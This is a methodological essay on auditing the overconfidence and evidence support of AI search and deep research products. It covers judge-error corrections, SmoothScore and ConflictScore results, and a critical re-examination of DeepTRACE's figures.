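Across the 88 claims with a clear verdict, the model's average confidence was 91.4% and 94.3% of the claims were supported, so it was slightly underconfident. If we also counted the 12 claims with insufficient evidence as wrong, 83% of all 100 claims would be right, and the model would look overconfident unless it had given those 12 very low confidence scores. Neither result is precise, because only five claims were contradicted.

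The corrections made a bigger difference. Sonnet had marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted. Meyer and colleagues read all 20 and changed 15 to supported or insufficient evidence. Under the original labels, at most 80 claims could have been right, so the same confidence scores would have looked much too high.

The researchers found the same problem in a separate test of 100 trivia questions. Automatic scoring had marked "Hazell" wrong because the expected answer was "James Hazell". In another case, the answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly said eight. After they corrected such mistakes and dropped one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet.

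The researchers point out that a correct, confident answer wrongly marked as incorrect looks exactly like overconfidence. This matters more for better systems, because they make fewer real errors while marking errors continue. Sánchez's audit had a similar problem, as its grader rejected "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million". Under provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers stated with at least 80% confidence fell from 72% to about 50%.

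However, Meyer and colleagues checked only the claims marked as contradicted, so they could correct claims wrongly marked that way but could not find errors among the claims marked as supported. This one-sided check makes a system look better than it is. An auditor should have people read samples of both kinds of claims.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A sample of both kinds of label can also be used to correct the overall rate. The correction uses the judge's *sensitivity*, which is the share of truly unsupported statements that it marks as unsupported, and its *specificity*, which is the share of truly supported statements that it marks as supported.

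Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and marks 125 out of 1,000 statements (12.5%) as unsupported. The true rate is then about 3.6%, or 36 statements. The judge correctly flags 29 of these and wrongly flags 10% of the other 964, or 96 statements, for a total of 125. More than three-quarters of the flagged statements are therefore false alarms.

The general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, is

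true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the same judge, an observed rate of 40% gives (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or about 43%. This time the correction raises the rate, because the judge misses more unsupported statements than it flags by mistake. For this judge, the two kinds of error balance when the true rate is one third. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. The errors also shrink the difference between systems. An observed rate of 40% is about three times an observed rate of 12.5%, but after correction the higher rate is twelve times the lower one.

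DeepTRACE reports a rate of 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode. Readers can't correct this figure for the judge's errors because Venkit and colleagues didn't publish the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

The corrected rate is also less certain than the observed one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for error in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge scored 1,000 independent statements, and people had labelled 100 supported and 100 unsupported ones to measure its errors. With this method, the 95% interval would be about 34% to 51% for the corrected rate of 43%, and 0% to about 11% for the corrected rate of 3.6%. At low rates, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so an auditor who expects few unsupported statements should devote most of the labelling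 to supported ones.

With too few labels, the formula can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue, one specificity estimate depended on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The formula also becomes unstable when a judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, so a judge that poor should be replaced.

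The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on confident statements as on hedged ones, which is doubtful. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that judge models were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, while human judges in a sample of 100 answers were not. The answers came from a question-answering task, so the bias may be weaker when a judge checks support. But if the judge wrongly marked hedged statements as unsupported, the two-by-two table would make the system's hedges look better placed than they were.

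In the invented report, the judge marked 40% of the confident statements and 60% of the hedged ones as unsupported. If the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% for both groups, the corrected rates are 43% and 71%, so the hedges seem quite informative. If its specificity is only 60% for hedged statements, their corrected rate falls to 50%, and most of the difference disappears. An auditor should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for confident and hedged statements. Systems with different numbers of sources also need separate estimates, because false matches are more likely with a longer source list.

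### Statements from the same report

The intervals above treat every statement as independent evidence, but statements from one report tend to be right or wrong together. If the agent misreads a page, every statement that relies on that page may be unsupported. If the agent stops searching too soon, a whole section may lack evidence. A report's writing style is also likely to be consistent, so its confidence scores cluster.

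An auditor who ignores how results are grouped will think they are more precise than they are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors for tests that ask several questions about the same passage or translate the same question into several languages. Allowing for the groups made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one reading test and 1.10 times on another. The effect depends on the data, so an auditor has to measure it.

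*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites the standard formula from survey sampling:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (statements per report − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between statements in the same report, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they all have the same result. Dividing the number of statements by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent statements that would provide the same precision. Suppose an audit covers 100 reports of 40 statements each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 4.9, so the 4,000 statements provide about as much precision as 816 independent ones. For an observed rate of 40%, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 if all the statements were independent.

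Longer reports help little. If each of the 100 reports had 142 statements, the average for GPT-5's deep research mode, the audit would contain 14,200 statements but give only as much information as about 940 independent ones. Money is therefore better spent on collecting more reports than on checking more statements in each. The usual adjustment for grouped data also becomes unreliable with few groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard confidence intervals for small or grouped test sets.

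One practical method is to draw whole reports at random from the audit, with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results reflects the differences between reports. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with 82 scientific papers and 10,000 repetitions. Its judge, GPT-5.4, classified pairs of review comments as similar or not. In a human-labelled sample, it had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so each repetition drew a new sensitivity and specificity around those values before applying the Rogan–Gladen correction. The resulting interval accounts for both the judge's errors and the grouping of comments by paper.

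Reports on closely related questions, such as DeepTRACE's two opposing questions about bottled water, may use many of the same pages. An auditor with questions like these should draw whole topics, with all their reports, instead of individual reports.

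## Scoring conclusions drawn from mixed evidence

A support matrix works well for a statement that a single page can confirm or contradict, but less well for a conclusion drawn from many pages. Suppose a report cites five studies and concludes, "The compound slows memory loss." Three found an effect in mice, one found an effect only at high doses, and one found a small effect in people that faded after a month. Every source partly backs the conclusion, so its label depends on how the auditor treats partial support. Neither "supported" nor "unsupported" shows how far the conclusion goes beyond the five studies taken together.

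Singha Roy and colleagues built SmoothScore, a measure of smoothing, for such cases. They define a smoothed claim as one that overstates the evidence and draws on several pieces of it, some of which support at least part of the claim. In one of their examples, a user asked which of two ways of training models on text and images looked more promising. One breaks pictures into word-like tokens and predicts them in sequence. The other, Stable Diffusion, builds a picture by removing noise. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the token approach and cited the paper on Emu3, a token model, as some of its strongest evidence. In that paper, Emu3 beat a Stable Diffusion model in human ratings but scored lower on an automatic test. A checker that stopped at the human ratings would have found support for the claim and missed the lower test score in the same paper.

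### SmoothScore step by step

GPT-5-mini carries out the first four of the method's five steps, and GPT-5 carries out the last. The paper's worked example follows one claim through all five. The claim comes from a report on whether reinforcement learning would become the main way to improve reasoning models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and the rewards are "verifiable" when a program can check the output, as with a maths answer.

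The model copies each of the report's main conclusions in full. One was that reinforcement learning, especially with verifiable rewards, would become "a mainstream component of reasoning-model training".

To collect evidence, two agents read the full text of each document the report cites. The support agent looks for findings that make the claim more plausible. The skeptic agent looks for findings that contradict the claim, confirm a limit it already admits, or show a rival approach succeeding. Each agent returns exact quotations, explains how each one bears on the claim, and rates its strength. For this claim, the support agent found 61 items, including one model's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on a maths competition during reinforcement learning. The skeptic agent found 77, including a strong reasoning model trained on only 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning.

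A model lists the aspects of the claim that each document discusses, then merges the lists. The main aspects here were how well the method works and on which tasks, how much it depends on reliable checking, and how practical it is.

The model groups quotations into aspects by topic, regardless of which side they favour. The aspect "large gains on tasks with objective checks" had 31 supporting items and 9 objections from the skeptic agent, and was the only aspect with more support than objections.

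**Score the claim.** The judge gives a score from 1 to 5, and each score corresponds to the smallest change that would make the claim faithful to the evidence:

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat; the conclusion otherwise stands |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or the certainty |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
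| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The judge must use only the evidence supplied and must not decide by counting the items on each side. It must assess the claim as worded, so one sound counterexample refutes "always works" but not "can work".

The prediction about reinforcement learning scored 2, even though the skeptic agent had found more items than the support agent. The judge concluded that the prediction largely held but should mention that the method needs tasks with reliable checks. A score of 1 would also be defensible, because the rubric gives a 1 when the claim's wording already allows for the objections. The judge's objections showed that reinforcement learning would not suit every task or displace every rival, but the report had not predicted that it would do either.

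The judge's prompt also contains two conflicting instructions. The first is to derive the score from the smallest repair. The second is that the repair labels "are not the test" and the judge should weigh the evidence directly. An auditor who reuses the prompt should keep only one of them.

### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues scored 5,674 conclusions from 868 reports. The reports answered 125 questions from four datasets: ResearcherBench, ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. From the last two, the researchers kept only open questions that required combining many sources, so the results may not apply to simple factual questions.

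The table gives the range across the four datasets, with the shares recalculated from the published score distributions. The researchers call a score of 3 or more "material smoothing" and a score of 4 or more "severe smoothing".

| System | Mean score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
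| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Even the two best systems materially smoothed about a quarter of their conclusions. Gemini materially smoothed nearly all of its conclusions, and severely smoothed between a fifth and a third of them.

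Gemini also cited the most documents, averaging 31 to 49 per report, compared with 9 to 15 for Luna. Across the 28 combinations of system and dataset, smoothing tended to increase with the number of documents cited (rank correlation 0.37), but this result was just short of conventional statistical significance and treats four results from the same system as independent. Having more material to compress doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the correlation within systems was 0.03, and QUEST smoothed more than most despite citing only about 9 to 11 documents per report. The within-system result also reduces the concern that the method is biased by longer source lists, which give the skeptic agent more chances to find an objection.

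The researchers describe three recurring patterns. In *unsupported composition*, a report combines separate findings into a conclusion that no source tested. One report named three techniques for making large models cheaper to run and concluded that using them together "ensures" that the models stay fast, a claim that scored 3. The sources covered each technique separately, and each technique can add delays.

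*Scope expansion* means stating a result without the conditions under which it held. In one example, which scored 4, a report concluded that image models based on self-attention, the mechanism behind most language models, need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. Its sources showed advantages in particular comparisons, but they also showed self-attention models that were at least as large as their rivals and that overfitted when data was scarce.

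*Premature closure* means presenting an open problem as solved. A report on training models across institutions that can't share their data concluded that one technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data. According to the sources, the technique reduces the problem, but performance still falls as the differences grow. The claim that it resolves the problem scored 5.

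The user's question can also encourage smoothing. The researchers saw more of it when a user asked for an overview of a whole topic, and when a user asked which of two approaches was more promising, because that wording presupposes a winner.

### How far to trust the scores

Two of the paper's authors scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within one point of each other on 96%. The judge matched the first annotator exactly on 56% and within one point on 93%. So the judge agreed with one researcher about as well as the two researchers agreed with each other, though people who had not helped to develop the measure might agree less. (The paper's figures for chance-corrected agreement between the judge and the first annotator differ slightly, at 0.62 in the text and 0.68 in the table.)

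The first annotator confirmed 62% of the claims that the judge flagged with a score of 3 or more. The paper doesn't report how many smoothed claims the judge missed, so readers can't correct the published rates for the judge's errors.

The average scores on the 73 claims, which came from only three of the systems, show which results are firmest:

| Scorer | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
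|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 (the judge used) | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four scorers put the systems in the same order, but the gap between Luna and Gemini is 0.75 points for the human annotator and 1.33 for GPT-5. The judges from Google and Anthropic produced even wider gaps, so favouritism towards Luna, another OpenAI model, is an unlikely explanation for GPT-5's result. The level of the scores is much less certain than the order, since Luna's average ranges from 1.71 to 2.88 depending on the judge. The finding that Gemini smooths more than Luna is therefore more reliable than any single percentage. The other four systems had no human check.

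The annotators used the judge's rubric, which treats the extracted evidence as complete, so their agreement can't show whether the skeptic agent missed a limitation or took a quotation out of context. In a separate test, reports improved when models rewrote them with the extracted evidence, which suggests the evidence was at least useful. A high score also doesn't show that a system ignored a limitation it had read, because several systems cited pages they had never opened.

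### Counting contradictions with ConflictScore

A simpler approach is to count the sources on each side. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split an answer into atomic claims and have a model label every source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. They then calculate two scores, both better when lower:

CS-C = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting source ÷ all claims

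CS-R = average over claims of [contradicting sources ÷ (supporting + contradicting sources)]

In the worked example, four of an answer's six claims have sources on both sides, so CS-C is 0.67. The answer's FActScore would be a perfect 1.0, because every claim has at least one supporting source. CS-R also measures how evenly the sources are split. A claim with three supporting sources and one contradicting source contributes 0.25, and an even split contributes 0.5. The average in the example is 0.38.

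A source that partly supports a statement counts as supporting it, which rewards careful wording. When asked whether everyone should get vaccinated, Perplexity answered yes without exceptions, although some of the pages it retrieved described exceptions. If the answer had named those exceptions, the same pages would have supported it.

The scores should be read together. A claim that every relevant source contradicts has no supporting source, so it doesn't count as a conflict and doesn't worsen CS-C, but it gets the worst possible score on CS-R.

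The labels seem fairly accurate. For 93% of 2,293 test items, the method correctly identified whether the sources conflicted. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the test data. But more than half of the items came from datasets that plant false passages among real ones, and those contradictions may be easier to spot than the partial disagreements in research literature.

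ConflictScore works poorly on reports that present both sides. Liu and colleagues had three models write 100 short reports each from conflicting pages, first with a plain prompt and then with two prompts that asked for balance. CS-C stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 throughout, and the most detailed prompt made one model's score worse. The researchers suspect that this is partly because sentences are split into separate claims. A sentence such as "One study found a benefit and another found none" can become two claims, each contradicted by a source, so a report could describe the disagreement fairly and still score badly. SmoothScore avoids much of this problem by keeping each conclusion whole.

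The two methods also detect different faults. If five mouse studies all found that a compound slows memory loss, a claim that it "slows memory loss" may have five partly supporting sources and no contradicting ones, so ConflictScore does not flag it. SmoothScore can penalise the claim for omitting "in mice". ConflictScore also gives every source equal weight, so a conspiracy website that contradicts a medical journal can count as a conflict. ConflictScore's advantage is that an auditor can check each label separately, whereas a SmoothScore depends on one overall judgment.

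The labels can also help a model revise its answers. When the researchers told four models about the conflicts in their sources, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. Part of that gain came from simply asking the models to pay attention to the evidence.

### When one study becomes a general rule

A summary can overstate its evidence even when it has only one source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. It looked for three changes: dropping a restriction on who or what a finding covers, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, a trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar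 better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but Llama 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for that group.

Three of the newer models, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B, did worst on medical abstracts. The share of their summaries with a broad conclusion was 26 to 73 percentage points higher than the share of abstracts with one, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers also compared several models' summaries with those that experts had written of the same medical articles for a journal. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, that odds ratio would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice as often.

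Prompting the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the original abstracts, and recommend Claude for summarizing. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the newest version, is weak because 40 of its 100 summaries contained broad conclusions, compared with only 20 of the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed significance. All these models are now old, and the newer Claude models in the SmoothScore study materially smoothed about half of their conclusions.

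A follow-up survey, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests a possible cause. Language models rated *generics* (unrestricted conclusions such as "parental warmth is protective") higher than laypeople or scientists did, so the models may be less likely to avoid them.

The 2025 study measures scope rather than stated confidence, and a summary can widen a claim while keeping its "may". The study also treats the original text as the standard, without checking whether that text was justified. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* found that, outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts than in the discussion sections of the same articles, so a summary could match an abstract exactly and still overstate the research. *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores how far claims in a paper's abstract and introduction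 go beyond the paper's own evidence. An auditor could use such a score to find sources that were overconfident before any AI system read them.

### Evidence the agent never cited

SmoothScore and ConflictScore both take the list of sources as given. If an agent cites eight favourable trials and omits eight unfavourable ones, a confident conclusion can get a perfect score on either measure. A more honest report that cites an unfavourable trial could score lower under SmoothScore, because the skeptic agent could then find evidence against the conclusion.

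This also makes systems harder to compare, because each is scored against its own sources. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang and colleagues ran 11,000 real queries and found that systems could return very different sources for the same query. Some of the difference between two systems' SmoothScores may therefore come from which sources they cited rather than how they wrote them up.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured how unrepresentative an agent's reading can be. They fixed a pool of documents for each question and scored every document from −1 (opposes the claim) to 1 (supports it). They compared the average score for the whole pool with the average for the documents the agent opened. On 36 debate topics, they let a public research agent search the pool with the supporting documents ranked first, then with the opposing ones first. Reordering the documents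 changed the average score of the first two the agent opened by 0.58. In 49% of runs, those two documents had a different overall direction (for, against or neutral) from the whole pool.

The researchers also propose a correction. A model first predicts the score of every document in the pool. Whenever the agent opens a document, the method compares the real score with the prediction and weights the error:

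weighted error = (real score − predicted score) ÷ (N × p × s)

Here N is the number of documents in the pool, p is the probability that the agent would choose this document, and s is the probability that the search would last that long. An error on a document with a 1% chance of selection gets 50 times the weight of an error on one with a 50% chance, because the unlikely document represents others that the agent would usually miss. The method averages these errors over the planned number of rounds, scales the result down to limit the effect of chance, and adds it to the average prediction.

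On the debate topics, the correction reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. But the predictions alone, which used nothing the agent had read, had an error of 0.24, so most of the improvement came from making predictions for the whole pool. The correction improved more on the predictions alone in a test of 200 questions from medical reviews, where the error was 0.174 using only the documents read, 0.257 using only the predictions and 0.158 with the correction.

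Auditors of commercial products can't use this method, because it requires a known pool of documents and the agent's selection probabilities. Xiao and colleagues got both by replacing the agent's search tool with their own. An auditor who can label every document in a fixed pool can compare the report with the pool directly, without the correction.

The user can also bias the search. Most earlier work on confirmation bias in language models examined how models weigh arguments they are given, while *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studied which evidence they choose to test. In a similar study of search, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models questions about fictional events and a small set of documents to search. In some runs, the user added a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it.

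The guess reduced accuracy most for Luna and Sol, the two models with the lowest SmoothScores, by 43.5 and 42 percentage points. The main problem was retrieval, since the share of searches that found any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 points for Luna and 41 for Sol. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 still found evidence against the guess about as often as before, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 22 points. Making agents read opposing evidence is therefore not always enough. When told to look for evidence against its leading answer, MiniMax opened such evidence more often but became less accurate.

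The experiment probably overstates how serious the retrieval problem is on the open web. The documents were typically under 20 words long, and the search tool matched keywords, so an agent that put the guessed name in its query would mostly get documents containing that name. Still, the result shows how a model can retrieve a poor set of sources even if it represents them fairly.

To catch missing evidence, an auditor needs a standard that doesn't depend on what the agent cited. Two test sets use reviews from Cochrane, which systematically gathers and assesses medical evidence. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) checks whether an agent reproduces a recent review's conclusion, stated certainty and reported harms. It tested open-weight agents, which failed mostly when they didn't find the latest review. Even those that had read it tended to word its conclusions too strongly. Three judge models graded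 the answers, and their scores differed on one penalty enough to change which agents could be ranked. Physicians had not yet checked the grades.

A published review can also leak the answer to the agent being tested. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared agents' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews and found that deep research agents from Perplexity and OpenAI did substantially worse under "clean-room" conditions designed to prevent such leaks. An auditor who wants to test how an agent weighs the underlying studies should therefore block access to the review and to pages that repeat its conclusions.

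## Whether deep research modes are less overconfident than AI search

Deep research agents search for longer and read more pages than AI search engines, so they have more chances to find evidence against their first answer. That might make their wording more careful. DeepTRACE appears to be the only published audit that measures overconfidence in both kinds of product, and Venkit and colleagues write in its abstract that deep research modes "reduce overconfidence". The evidence for this is much weaker than it first appears, as we see when we compare each deep research mode with the same company's search mode and check where the search figures came from.

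### The questions and the main result

The 303 questions come from the sessions of the 2024 user study, after Venkit and colleagues removed duplicates and close paraphrases. Participants asked 135 of them about their own fields, for example "What are the most relevant models used in computational hydrology?" The other 168 are debate questions on topics from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that sets out the arguments on contentious issues. Only the debate questions count towards the overconfidence rate, the share of answers that are one-sided and get the top confidence score.

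Among the AI search engines, the overconfidence rate was 81.6% for Perplexity, 70.7% for GPT-4.5 with search, 29.5% for Bing Chat (now Copilot) and 19.4% for You.com. Every deep research mode with a published rate was below 20%: 19.6% for You.com, 15.2% for GPT-5, 11.2% for Gemini, 5.6% for Perplexity and 0% for Copilot's Think Deeper mode.

Venkit and colleagues describe overconfidence in the deep research modes as "consistently low" and count hedged language among the modes' strengths. The evidence for this reading is good. The five modes come from five companies, so one company's house style can't explain the result. Balanced answers don't explain it either, since the modes gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of the debate questions. Even when they argued only one side, the deep research modes usually used less emphatic language. If we pool the published rates, about 15%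 of their one-sided answers got the top confidence score, compared with about 73% of the search engines'.

The researchers find neither kind of product reliable across their eight metrics, and they don't claim that deep research is better overall. They criticise the deep research modes for long answers, irrelevant material and unsupported claims.

### Search and deep research from the same company

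The two groups contain different products, so comparing group averages mixes the effect of deep research with differences between companies. The audit includes both a search mode and a deep research mode from four companies. In each cell below, the first figure is for search and the second is for deep research. The last column is the overconfidence rate divided by the one-sided rate.

| Product | Overconfident | One-sided | One-sided answers with the top confidence score |
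|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 81.6% → 5.6% | 83.4% → 63.1% | 98% → 9% |
| Copilot | 29.5% → 0% | 48.7% → 94.8% | 61% → 0% |
| You.com | 19.4% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 63.1% | 38% → 31% |
| GPT-5 | 16.4% → 15.2% | 69.7% → 54.7% | 24% → 28% |

Perplexity and Copilot account for the whole effect. You.com's rate barely moved, because its deep research answers were one-sided more often but less often worded with full confidence. GPT-5's rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, entirely because its answers were one-sided less often. Its one-sided deep research answers got the top confidence score slightly more often than its one-sided search answers did. If GPT-5's deep research mode had been one-sided as often as its search mode, its overconfidence rate would have been about 19%.

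Chance could easily produce differences this small. With 168 questions, a rate near 16% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 8 points. The true effect of GPT-5's deep research mode could therefore range from a fall of 9 points to a rise of nearly 7. An audit of this size has a good chance of detecting a true difference only if it is about 11 points or more. The gap between 24% and 28% in the last column is even less certain, with a margin of about 12 points. Because both modes answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but the paper gives only totals.

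Even the total number of answers is unclear. A rate of 16.4% isn't possible with 168 answers, since 27 answers would give 16.1% and 28 would give 16.7%. Most of the other rates don't fit 168 answers either. The team probably failed to capture or score a few answers, since totals between 154 and 168 would fit nine of the ten products with an overconfidence rate. The exception is GPT-5's deep research mode, where no total up to 168 produces both the published one-sided rate of 54.67% and the overconfidence rate of 15.2%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different set of answers.

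### Perplexity and Copilot

The drops for Perplexity and Copilot are much too large to be due to chance. Perplexity's rate fell by 76 points, with a margin of error of about 7.

The deep research answers were also less well supported. The share of relevant statements with no support in any listed source rose from 31.6% in Perplexity's search mode to 97.5% in its deep research mode, and from 23.1% to 90.2% for Copilot. Taken at face value, the results show that both products were less emphatic in deep research mode, but that their listed sources supported few of their relevant statements. An answer that scores 4 for confidence, which the judge's instructions define as "clear and fairly confident", never counts as overconfident under DeepTRACE's rule. If most of these unsupported statements still sounded fairly confident, the two modes that rank as least overconfident under that rule would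 rank as most overconfident under a measure based on source support.

However, the support figures are doubtful, because Copilot's and Perplexity's don't fit their citation figures. Copilot's Think Deeper answers averaged about seven accurate citations but only about 0.5 relevant statements with any support.

The judge also checked statements only against the sources an answer listed. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, found that between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by pages the system retrieved but never cited. If Perplexity and Copilot listed only some of the pages they had read, some of the statements counted as unsupported were supported by unlisted pages. Counting those pages would lower the unsupported rates, but probably not by enough to bring the 97.5% rate down to the level of the search modes.

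These two modes also may not have done much deep research. Think Deeper listed 3.6 sources per answer, fewer than the 4.0 for Copilot's search mode. Perplexity's deep research mode listed 7.7. GPT-5's ordinary search mode listed more than either, at 13.5. A source list can omit pages that a system read, but these numbers are small for deep research, which Java and colleagues define by the breadth of its searches. The deep research modes from GPT-5 and You.com listed more sources (18.3 and 57.2) but showed no clear improvement over search. Gemini's mode listed 33.2 sources and had a low overconfidence rate, but the audit has no Gemini search mode to compare it with.

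Another possible explanation is that the browser scripts captured the wrong text. A script might have saved a page's progress messages, or the plan that an agent shows before it starts, together with only part of the answer. The judge would mark most of that text as irrelevant, and no source would support it. The text would also be neutral on the debate question, which DeepTRACE's rule counts as one-sided, and it would not sound strongly confident. The audit would then record few relevant statements, little support, a high one-sided rate and no overconfidence, which is the pattern in Copilot's results. This is only a guess, and checking the saved answers would settle it quickly. But the 0% overconfidence rate may not reflect how Copilot words its answers.

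### Search figures from 2024

DeepTRACE dates its results to 27 August 2025. The 2024 study had audited three of the same search engines (You.com, Bing Chat and Perplexity) with the same 303 questions and eight metrics. Venkit and colleagues dated those findings to August 2024.

Both papers publish 11 figures for each of these three engines: three averages (sources, statements, and citations per statement) and the eight metrics. All 33 figures are identical to the last decimal place. In both papers, for example, Perplexity averages 18.8 statements per answer, 83.4% of its answers are one-sided, 81.6% are overconfident, and 49.0% of its citations are accurate.

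The confidence scores match almost as closely. In both papers, 56 of You.com's debate answers, 160 of Perplexity's and 83 of Bing Chat's got the top score. For the expertise questions, Venkit and colleagues reported 106, 115 and 113 top scores in 2024, and DeepTRACE has 101, 110 and 108, each exactly five lower. That would happen if the team had taken the old results and dropped five questions on which all three engines had got the top score.

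Answers vary from run to run, and these companies had a year to change their products, so a fresh set of answers would almost certainly have changed at least a few of the 33 figures. The team therefore very probably reused its 2024 results for these three engines, although it doesn't say so in the paper. Reusing old results is fine if readers know about it. The match is no reason to doubt the deep research figures, which are new.

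For Perplexity, Copilot and You.com, the audit probably compares a search engine from August 2024 with a deep research mode from August 2025. Any general change during that year in how these companies trained their models to write would look like an effect of deep research.

The judge probably changed too. If the team reused the old scores, GPT-4o scored the search answers and GPT-5 scored the deep research answers. Any difference in how the two models choose between a 4 and a 5 would especially affect Perplexity's search mode, because 160 of its debate answers got a 5. If GPT-5 had given most of those a 4, the 81.6% rate would have fallen sharply without any change in the answers.

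The results fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-5's search mode is ordinary search, but it doesn't appear in the 2024 study, and DeepTRACE reports it in the same table as the deep research modes. Its overconfidence rate is 16.4%, well within their range. Every rate in that table is below 20%, while the rates in the table of search engines run from 19.4% to 81.6%. The low rates may therefore have as much to do with when and how the team measured them as with deep research.

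You.com's results suggest that the change of judge doesn't explain everything. You.com too probably had a change of judge, with a year between measurements, yet its rate stayed the same. A much stricter judge should have lowered it. Its share of one-sided answers with the top score fell only from 38% to 31%, while Perplexity's fell from 98% to 9%. So either the change of judge affected the scoring of Perplexity's writing style much more than You.com's, or Perplexity's answers changed.

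The team could separate these explanations with little effort by having one judge rescore the saved answers from both years. That would remove the effect of the judge but not of the year. Removing the effect of the year would require more search answers from the same period as the deep research ones, which today's products can't provide.

### Which models the products ran

Deep research accounts for little of the drop in overconfidence between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with search (70.7%) and GPT-5 deep research (15.2%). The rate for GPT-5 with search is 16.4%, which is 54.3 points below GPT-4.5 with search and only 1.2 points above GPT-5 deep research. Nearly all of the drop therefore came with the newer model, or with something else that changed between the two tables.

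The first of these products may not have run GPT-4.5. Its name is "GPT 4.5" in the results table but "SearchGPT" in the confidence chart, and SearchGPT was a search prototype that OpenAI released in 2024 and later folded into ChatGPT. The 2024 study has no results for this product to compare the figures with.

The GPT-5 pair is the best comparison in the audit, but it may also be confounded. According to *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT's deep research mode runs on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released before GPT-5. If that was true in August 2025, the team selected "GPT-5 deep research" from the GPT-5 menu, but o3 wrote the reports. The two modes would then differ in model as well as in how they search, and the difference in models could have hidden either a benefit or a harm of deep research.

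### One score for 12 statements or for 142

DeepTRACE gives each answer a single confidence score, so a few hedges in a long report can keep it out of the top category. GPT-4.5's search answers averaged 12 statements, compared with about 35 for GPT-5's search answers and about 142 for its deep research reports.

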